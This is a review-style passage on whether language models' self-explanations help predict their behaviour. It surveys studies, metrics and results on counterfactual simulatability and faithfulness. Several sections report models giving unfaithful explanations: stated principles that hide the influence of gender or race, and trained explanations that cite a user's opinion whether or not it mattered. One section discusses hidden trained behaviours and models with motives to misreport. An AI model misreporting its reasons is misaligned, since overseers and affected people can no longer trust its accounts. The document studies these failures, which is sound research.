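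None of the four kinds of explanation reliably reduced the average error. Without explanations, the error was 0.10 for one task model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it was between 0.09 and 0.10 for the first and between 0.08 and 0.10 for the second.

Mills and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 was able to use a good explanation. They built an artificial task model with a simple known formula and wrote accurate explanations of it. A rough description of the formula reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4's failure to use explanations is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the four real methods' poor results, though the artificial model was much simpler than the real ones.

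Ten people each worked for 40 hours, predicting the answers to a sample of the same questions. Overall, none of the explanations clearly helped them either. But on hiring decisions, some explanations helped them and not GPT-4, which was already better than people at predicting most of the answers. A test with a capable simulator can therefore miss a benefit to people.

Simulators can also make a system look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people who used the same AI agent for the same 165 tasks. The models playing users were more cooperative than the people and objected less when something went wrong, and models asked to rate the agent often gave it higher ratings than people did. The experiment didn't involve explanations, but its results are a reason to test an explanation with people before claiming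 that it helps them.

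## Testing whether language models' self-explanations predict their behaviour

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model nearly always produces a fluent reason. Researchers use counterfactual simulation to test whether that reason helps predict the model's behaviour. A simulator reads the explanation and predicts the model's answers to changed inputs. The results depend heavily on which changed inputs the researchers choose and on how much the simulator could have predicted without the explanation.

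### Precision and generality

Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" too. If it answers no, that answer is correct, but the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers questions about birds.

Yanda Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) built a test on this idea in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (A different Chen led the study in which 26 people talked through their decisions.) In one real case they found, GPT-4 answered that a BLT would be hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

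For each explanation, language models wrote six or ten related questions. A simulator then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. Chen and colleagues dropped the questions for which it implied nothing, and compared the implied answers with the ones the model actually gave:

precision = (1/|C|) Σ 1[h(x′) = M(x′)]

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″)

C is the set of remaining questions, h(x′) is the simulator's prediction for question x′, M(x′) is the model's answer, and α measures how similar two of the questions are. An explanation that leads to eight right predictions out of ten has a precision of 0.8. "All birds can fly" is more general than "eagles can fly" because it applies to more varied questions. An explanation needs both precision and generality, because one that applies only to near-copies of the original question can be precise but teach the reader very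 little.

Human simulators used their own common sense to fill gaps in the explanations. If a model explained that omnivores can use chopsticks, simulators were supposed to infer that it would answer yes when asked whether pigs can. A model that followed its explanation but classified pigs as herbivores would get a lower precision score, so the score partly depends on whether the model's factual assumptions match the simulator's.

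To check the measure, Chen and colleagues made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen. Precision was 83.4% for normal explanations and 38.2% for these forced ones. The measure can therefore detect an explanation that supports an answer the model did not choose. This is an easy test, though, because the unfaithful explanations that worry researchers usually support the answer the model gave.

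GPT-4 agreed with human simulators about as well as they agreed with each other. On general-knowledge questions, Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 between people. The figures were 0.30 and 0.27 on a second task, which involved choosing the better of two replies to an online post. People agreed so little on this task that matching them is an easy standard to meet. Chen and colleagues kept human simulators for the knowledge questions and used GPT-4 as the simulator for the second task.

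GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on the knowledge questions and 92% to 93% on the replies, several points higher than GPT-3.5's. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they have no baseline because nobody made predictions without the explanations. Average precision on the knowledge questions was 79.8%, and the models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly. If the related questions were about as hard, a reader who ignored the explanations and always predicted the right answer would have scored almost as well.

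Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing people rated it, and its precision, and this finding may last longer. Across four explanations of each question, the correlation averaged 0.012, or 0.021 using ranks. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.388, so they weren't pure noise. The precision scores were noisy too, since each came from at most ten questions, and this could hide a modest correlation. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that training a model to write explanations people like will also make them more accurate.

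### Summaries and medical advice

A yes-or-no answer is easy to score, but nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each explanation into small units of information. If a model explains that a summary should contain the key event and any quotations, a new article counts as a test case only if it has both. Precision is the share of those units that appear in the model's summary of the new article.

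GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice, based on human annotation. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves better on tasks that require a skill than on those that require knowledge.

There are other possible reasons for the gap. GPT-4 Turbo also did the splitting, and annotators accepted its work on 96% of the news explanations but only 57% of the medical ones. Only 52 of the 90 medical counterfactuals it wrote contained everything the explanation required. Good advice can also change for good reasons. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone with chest pain during exercise, who might be told to warm up properly. If the same person mentions a new high-caffeine supplement, the model may tell them to stop taking it. The second answer lowers precision, but it doesn't show that the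 first explanation was unfaithful.

Limpijankit and colleagues also found that precision rose to 1.00 when the model was given its earlier explanation while writing, which shows that the scoring can give high marks to a model that follows its explanation. But this study has no baseline either, and most readers would expect a news summary to mention the key event even without seeing the model's explanation.

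### Choosing which inputs to change

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline and reconsidered how to choose counterfactuals. They object that earlier methods that insert random words often produce sentences that are incoherent or irrelevant to the decision. They also object that changing one feature at a time can't reveal how features interact and can create impossible cases. When they applied one such method to medical records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

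A counterfactual can also be too far from the original. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from the 2023 study, a model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to justify the answer that the hummingbird is heavier. The simulator then has to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't help unless the simulator also has the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

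Mayne and colleagues looked for pairs of similar cases that already existed in a dataset. They grouped numbers such as age into ranges and paired records that differed in at most two features. A simulator might see a model's diagnosis for one heart patient and have to predict its diagnosis for another patient with a different age and cholesterol level. They took 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving a company, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

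The employee records are synthetic, and a program generated the moral dilemmas. The pairs are balanced by the true outcome, such as whether the patient had heart disease, whereas Hase and Bansal balanced theirs by whether the model's output changed. If the model seldom changed its answer, a simulator could therefore do well by repeating the first one.

The score also depends on how much the two cases differ. When Mayne and colleagues allowed one, three or five differences, explanations helped less as the number rose. A single score therefore describes how well explanations work for a chosen number of differences, and a researcher could raise it by choosing more similar cases.

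### Normalized Simulatability Gain

As in the two-round counterfactual test with students, the simulator predicts the task model's answer to the second case first without and then with an explanation of its answer to the first. If A₀ is accuracy without explanations and A₁ is accuracy with them, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed a net 30% of the simulator's errors. A rise from 0.60 to 0.72 also gives 0.30, although the raw gain is twice as large. When baseline accuracy is very high, small chance differences in accuracy change the NSG a lot. For example, a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 gives an NSG of 0.50.

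Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including several of the strongest available at the start of 2026. Five language models acted as simulators, four of which were also among the 18. The table gives the simulators' average results for six of the 18 models. The last column gives the share of explanations after which all five simulators were wrong.

| Task model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five wrong |
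|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations improved predictions on average for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score, so beyond a fairly low level of ability, more capable models don't give better explanations. Random variation in the task models' answers explains only part of the remaining error. For Gemma 3 27B, a simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 91%.

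The averages combine subjects with very different results. NSG was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's NSG there was −30.4%.

The score also depends on the simulator. With explanations, Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, and the stronger Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after dividing by the room for improvement, as these figures give an NSG of 34% for Qwen3-32B and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. Simulators that share more of the task model's abilities have less to gain from its explanations, as the earlier work on simulator shortcuts would suggest.

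Some of the gain arises because, without explanations, the simulators too often expected the task model to change its answer. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. Mayne and colleagues rightly regard this as correcting the simulator's bias. But an explanation gives reasons for the original answer, and any persuasive argument for that answer might lead a simulator to predict no change. If the task models kept their answer on about 65% of the pairs, the drop in these errors alone would account for all of Qwen3-32B's 11.9-point gain.

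### When every simulator was wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. This happened with 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the task model. The name is a little too strong, because the definition doesn't require the simulators to have been right before reading the explanation, and some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

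In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. A reader who trusted the stated principle would not have expected gender to affect the choice.

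Overall, the income data don't suggest that models hide their use of sensitive characteristics. Changes in education and occupation made these failures more common, while changes in race, sex and age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter to the task. However, an average result doesn't rule out discrimination in a particular case. The lawyer examining the bank's classifier would look for cases like one in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained an income prediction without mentioning race or marital status, but changed its prediction when those two features changed.

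### Explanations written by another model

The gain would be poor evidence that models have special self-knowledge if any sensible argument for the same answer helped simulators just as much. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's own explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same case. They used the three strongest models in each family and excluded simulators related to the model that wrote the explanation.

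| Family of the task model | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in points | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

Self-explanations improved predictions more than outsiders' explanations in every model family, and the differences were statistically clear but small. Because the simulators were already right about 70% of the time, an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG is only about 0.5 to 1.2 points of accuracy. Explanations written by an outsider still produced roughly nine tenths of the gain.

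One case illustrates the remaining tenth. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee who had more education and had worked there longer. All five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

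Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model has information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks. For most of the model families, this information could come from reasoning the model wrote before answering. The Gemma models wrote no such reasoning and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest among the five families.

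The swap doesn't fully test how well an outsider could explain the task model, because the other model was explaining its own answer, which happened to be the same. The experiment can't rule out that an outsider who had studied hundreds of the task model's decisions would explain them better than the task model does.

### The questions mattered more than the explanations

In Hong and Roth's first study, the people's accuracy rose by two percentage points, or roughly 15 extra correct answers out of about 700, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

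The study is more informative about the choice of counterfactuals, because it compares seven ways of making them. Three language models wrote some of the questions, and the others came from fixed kinds of edit. One edit replaced a word such as "all" with a weaker one such as "some". Participants predicted GPT-4's answers to these questions with 82% accuracy before seeing any explanation. Another edit added a condition meant to reverse the answer. For example, a question about whether Mount Fuji's summit would show above the Sea of Japan was changed to suppose that the oceans were 4,000 meters deeper. Accuracy on these questions was 36% before explanations, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy before explanations thus varied by 46 points between types of question, while explanations changed accuracy by between -2 and +6 points.

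Participants' comments help explain why the gains were so small. When a question was close to the original, participants expected the same answer and were usually right without help. When a question introduced a new condition, the explanation often didn't mention it. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. Sometimes a convincing detail in the explanation led people to abandon a correct prediction.

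The study also used model simulators, and their gains were much larger, averaging about 31 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. But the models, unlike people, could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7% when it had the explanations. Most of that improvement came from answering more questions: the share it answered rose from 56.6% to 91.4%, while its accuracy on those rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. On questions that people had also answered, the model simulator's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

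### Reasoning compared with highlighted evidence

In their later study, Hong and Roth had GPT-5-mini predict smaller models' answers to a second question about a passage. They also compared self-explanations with feature attributions turned into sentences. An attribution method found the sentence or word in the passage that had most influenced the first answer, and a template added wording such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentence". The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to GPT-5-mini's accuracy.

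| Explanation | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Influential sentence and word together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| The same sentence and word, rewritten fluently | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |

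Step-by-step reasoning was the most useful type of explanation for every model. A quoted sentence was far more useful than a justification written after the answer. For Llama-3, it was also far more useful than a randomly chosen sentence, which added only 4.5 points.

GPT-5-mini's instructions included both questions, the task model's first answer and any explanation, but not the passage. An explanation that quoted or described the passage therefore supplied facts that GPT-5-mini otherwise had to guess. In one example, it had to predict an answer about the founding of an "Office of Eastern Medicine" and guessed 1890. After reading that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the task model would give no answer. The explanation had supplied a fact about the passage, but perhaps no information about the task model itself. This fits the earlier finding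 that most of the benefit of Llama-3's reasoning remained when GPT-5-mini used it to predict other models.

In the lower half of the table, adding the influential word to the influential sentence cut the gain for Llama-3 from 16.9 to 8.9 points, even though it removed no information. A fluent rewrite of the same evidence cut the gain to 1.7. Hong and Roth conclude that fluency doesn't make explanations more useful. The result also shows how sensitive a model simulator can be to wording. When DeepSeek-R1 was the simulator, Llama-3's reasoning still added 17.9 points, but the influential sentence added only 3.9.

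Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help simulators more than later justifications do. The 2023 experiment and Hong and Roth's first study found little difference between the two. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models' short explanations to users helped simulators more than their reasoning did, although the reasoning was over five times as long. Reasoning about a passage may have done so well here because it tends to repeat the passage.

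### Rewarding models for being predictable

A score that researchers can calculate automatically can also serve as a training target. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to write reasoning from which a simulator can predict their behaviour. (The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.)

Most of the experiments add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The model writes out its reasoning and answers. A simulator reads the reasoning and predicts what the model would have answered without the remark. If the prediction is wrong, the untrained version of the model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the successful rewrite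 and less likely to produce the original reasoning. The model may still follow the cue, but its reasoning must say so when it does, and only then.

In one example, a user described eating their husband's last donut and suggested it was no big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to fit the user's view.

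Hase and Potts score these experiments with the geometric mean of two rates:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. A simulator that never predicts influence has zero recall, so its G-mean, the geometric mean of the two, is also zero, however rare the influence is. On a standard set of exam questions, training raised the G-mean by 35 points. The gains on four other datasets ranged from 31 to 48 points. Training also helped with unfamiliar cues and with subjects the model hadn't trained on. Just describing the test to a model helped much less.

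Accuracy on generic counterfactuals, which a language model wrote by changing the question in various ways, rose by only about two points. It didn't rise at all for the exam questions. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict from its first answer alone, not because its reasoning was better. Training on this score can make a model's behaviour more consistent without making its explanations more faithful.

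Training also helped little with cues that count against an answer, such as a hidden note marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained a model directly on these dissuading cues, and it learned the training examples perfectly. On new questions, however, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an answer. They cite earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly as a possible explanation, but haven't established the cause.

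Training also did not carry over between planted cues and generic counterfactuals. A possible reason comes from another experiment, in which Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the counterfactual. The model then had to explain in advance how a cue would affect it, without knowing which cue was coming. It might describe how it would treat a hidden answer key when the next question contained a professor's opinion, in which case its explanation did not help the simulator.

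## What successful prediction shows about the model

An explanation that improves predictions of a model's answers doesn't necessarily convey what drives the model, though researchers often conclude that it does. Mayne and colleagues base their score on the idea that learning a model's real reasons for one answer makes its answers to similar questions easier to predict. Even if that is true, unfaithful explanations might help too. Mayne and colleagues accept this, which is why they checked whether other models' explanations helped just as much.

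### Right predictions from the wrong feature

An explanation can lead to correct predictions by citing a feature that only correlates with the real cause. Lakkaraju and Bastani constructed an explanation that left out race and gender but matched 98.2% of the outputs of a bail classifier that used both.

They also prove a condition under which such explanations exist. Write L(F, G) for the share of cases in which F and G give different outputs. Let E be the best explanation of a classifier B, and let B₊ be the closest imitation of B that uses only features people find acceptable. Then some explanation E₊ also uses only acceptable features and satisfies

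L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2 · L(B₊, B) + ε

where ε is the fidelity lost by limiting the explanation of B₊ to acceptable features. If E disagrees with the classifier in 1% of cases, B₊ disagrees in 1.5% and ε is 0.5%, then E₊ disagrees in at most 4.5%. So if acceptable features can substitute for race, an innocent-looking explanation can predict the classifier well.

Suppose the bank's classifier rejects people by postcode, and most people in the rejected postcodes have low incomes. An explanation that cites low income will predict most decisions correctly. But it will wrongly predict approval for an applicant who gets a raise, stays at the same address and applies again, because the raise breaks the correlation between income and postcode that made the explanation accurate.

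A simulation test can detect that an explanation names the wrong feature, such as income instead of postcode, only if it includes inputs where the two don't vary together. Mayne and colleagues take their pairs from real records, so if two features always vary together, no pair will differ in only one of them. An explanation that named the wrong one could then get the maximum score of 1, which they describe as perfectly faithful. Editing one feature alone would create the missing pairs, but it can also produce impossible cases, which is why they prefer real records.

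### Faithful explanations that don't help

Chen and colleagues, who proposed the eagles-and-penguins test, note that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but that no person can predict its answers by reading them. A computer can predict the answers by running the model, so whether a faithful explanation enables prediction depends on who or what receives it.

A language model may also answer the same question differently on different runs, so even an accurate explanation of one answer may not predict the next. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, this randomness accounted for only part of the simulators' errors.

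### Faithfulness or usefulness

Chen and colleagues call simulatability a special case of faithfulness. They note that earlier researchers usually measured faithfulness by training a second model to predict the first model's outputs from its explanations. Simulatability is the same measurement with a person making the predictions. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) finds that the leakage-adjusted score rests on a similar assumption, that explanations are faithful if they make a model easier to simulate.

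Other researchers treat simulatability as a measure of usefulness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* defines an explanation as useful to the extent that it lets someone reproduce the model's behaviour on new inputs, and treats faithfulness as a separate, internal property. Sun trains a separate simulator for each explanation method and uses its score to approximate the method's value to people, citing an established correlation between the two. It is doubtful that this correlation holds generally, since the leakage-adjusted score hardly tracked crowdworkers' ratings. Hong and Roth accept the special-case definition but say they use simulatability to measure usefulness.

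This disagreement is partly about what "faithful" means. The misleading bail explanation is 98.2% faithful if the word means that a predictor can recover the model's outputs, but badly unfaithful if it means, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, that the explanation reflects what drives those outputs. A lawyer investigating discrimination needs the second definition. The usefulness view avoids this problem but provides less assurance than it seems to, because an explanation that helps someone predict the outputs may still mislead an applicant who acts on it.

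*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) is a position paper that proposes judging self-explanations by whether people can act on them. It argues that self-explanations are highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very useful. It mentions simulatability only in a footnote, as a concept rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that existing tests can establish faithfulness. Removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the edited content mattered. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after researchers delete every word that expressed one, in which case the answer may stay the same because the model didn't use the input. Both objections also apply to counterfactual simulation.

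Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability a "necessary complement" to faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they also recommend evaluating self-explanations as arguments, not as accounts of how the model reached its conclusion. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the need for faithfulness depends on how the explanation is used. A doctor can check a model's argument for a diagnosis against the patient's test results, even if the model didn't reach the diagnosis that way. But a lawyer who relies on a bank's explanation of its classifier to rule out discrimination needs the explanation to be true of the classifier. Herrewijnen and colleagues report no experiments, so how well people use such arguments remains to be tested.

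### Defects that researchers planted

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly if they know what the model relies on, for instance because they trained it to rely on a particular feature. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the network labelled 97% of them as the animal paired with them in training, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

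Most of the 15 attribution methods tested put considerable weight on the background. Thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the background, where 1 means identical images. The other two scored below 0.08, though all 15 did well against a more lenient ideal.

Guided Backpropagation and several related methods failed a different test. Their maps hardly changed when researchers replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers, so the maps can't reflect what those layers had learned.

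Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, the model's predictions and maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

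Participants rejected models with other defects more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on predictions in a subject they know nothing about. All participants saw a map, so the study can't show how much the maps added.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a control group and asked what happens when people don't know what to look for. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in one class of training images, including X-rays of hands and knees. They then added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes, and counted the model as relying on it if more than 85% of those images moved to the class with the signal. To count as normal, a model had to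 stay below 10% for every signal.

The maps often marked the tag even when the model ignored it. On hand X-rays, their similarity to a map of the tag alone ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and from 0.46 to 0.61 for normal models. On dog pictures, the two ranges were almost the same. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that the model relied on it.

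In the accompanying study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for deployment. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some were told about possible false signals. The table gives their median ratings.

| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, model using the signal | Told, normal model | Told, model using the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
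| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user defines. It was the only method with which people rejected the defective model, and they did so only if they had been warned. The warning probably mattered because people wouldn't think to test for a hospital tag they didn't suspect.

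Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who hadn't been warned. The medians are slightly more encouraging. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the defective model's median rating by a point, to 3, without lowering the normal model's. But a rating of 3 means the person was undecided, and an undecided person might still deploy the model.

Predicting outputs might not have revealed the model's reliance on the tag either. On X-rays without a tag, a model that relies on tags and one that ignores them can give the same answers, so someone could predict both perfectly without learning that one of them uses tags.

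### Causes found by editing prompts

Planted defects may be unlike the causes of ordinary behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to find causes that nobody had planted. It works in four steps:

1. A language model answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
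3. An agent tries roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 new responses to each version. Another model applies the fixed question to every response.
4. A judge model rates how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused it.

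The labels for the test come from these measured rates. Each claim states that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues marked a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more and false if it had changed the rate by 15 or less, and they discarded claims in between. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought those edits worth trying. The labels don't depend on whether the agent's written explanation was right.

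The researchers also dropped a claim if its cause was vague, if the edit changed several things at once, or if the effect disappeared when another agent made the same edit in its own words. The last check partly addresses the worry about commas. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims passed all the filters.

The method can also expose an unfaithful reason. When Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always picked *Phineas and Ferb* from the original list and described the show in its reasoning as a big hit. It picked the show in 30 of 30 responses when the show was listed first, but in only 4 of 30 when it was listed last. A reader who believed the stated reason would have predicted the choice correctly for the original list, but usually wrongly when the show was listed last.

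"Cause" here means a feature of the prompt that changes the behaviour. The experiments don't show how the network turns that feature into an answer.

### Three tools that didn't improve predictions

Karvonen and colleagues then had another AI model predict whether each claim was true, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read the network's activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The tools were an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about these numbers; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; and a sparse autoencoder, which separates them into labelled patterns.

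The table shows the results for Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
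| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly worsened Gemini's predictions. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B or on the unfiltered claims either. Karvonen and colleagues left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

The predictors did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus became better at recognising edits that made no difference (from 74% to 81%) but worse at recognising edits that made a difference (from 73% to 63%).

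The output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder produced an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one example, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel and chose "xqc", copying a default value from an unrelated tool in the prompt. The predictor first guessed correctly, from the conversation alone, that changing the default would matter. It then saw the autoencoder's descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, and because xqc is one, it wrongly concluded that the change wouldn't matter.

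Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a hidden behaviour into a model and asked an auditor to find it. Such training tends to leave content in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for concepts that are active as the model's reply begins but absent from the conversation. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually already in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", and a list of active concepts doesn't show the auditor which of the many visible features mattered.

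The null result has several possible explanations. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, or they may contain it in a form these tools don't reveal. Better instructions might also help. The predictors could only read activations, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. This excluded interpretability methods that work by changing activations. The highest achievable score is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict. Anyone with access to the model could try the edit, so the test is a proxy for harder questions that no edit can answer.

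### Explanations that mislead better simulators

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using the agent's explanations as examples. Five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted the effects of edits with and without the models' explanations. Before training, the explanations didn't help. After training, they helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently described specific effects and were often wrong.

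In a separate test, users described a dispute and said who they thought was at fault. Before training, Qwen3-8B's explanations almost never cited the user's opinion as an influence on its verdict. After training, they did so in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 82% of cases where it hadn't, so the model had learned to give this explanation almost regardless of whether it was true.

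The same explanations of the same model produced a gain with one simulator and a loss with another, even though their faithfulness hadn't changed. This is a problem for anyone who reads a simulatability gain as a measure of faithfulness. A wrong explanation that contains some useful hints may help a weak simulator, while a strong one already has the information in the hints, so the explanation adds only errors. Conversely, Karvonen and colleagues point out that weak simulators may fail to use a mostly correct explanation, and that strong ones leave little room for improvement.

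Karvonen and colleagues' results differ from the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, perhaps because Mayne's team had models classify short records, while Karvonen's team studied odd behaviour in long conversations. The two teams also disagree about self-knowledge. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about the effect of an edit, a model was no more accurate about its own behaviour than another model trained on the same data about that behaviour.

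### Rare failures and reasons to misreport

Mayne and colleagues say their score measures the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. With 5% to 15% of the explanations they tested, every simulator predicted incorrectly, even though explanations improved predictions on average for every model.

Even a perfect result would not rule out rare failures. If none of the 7,000 pairs tested had misled every simulator, the true rate of such misleading explanations could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300, by a standard calculation. This also assumes that the test cases resemble those the model handles in use. CHIVE is even less suited to rare events, because its agent investigates a behaviour only if it occurs in at least 30% of responses.

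These calculations treat failures as accidental. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether a model that explains itself faithfully when it has no reason to mislead would still do so when it has one. The misleading bail explanations show the effect of a motive to mislead, but the researchers had that motive, not the model.

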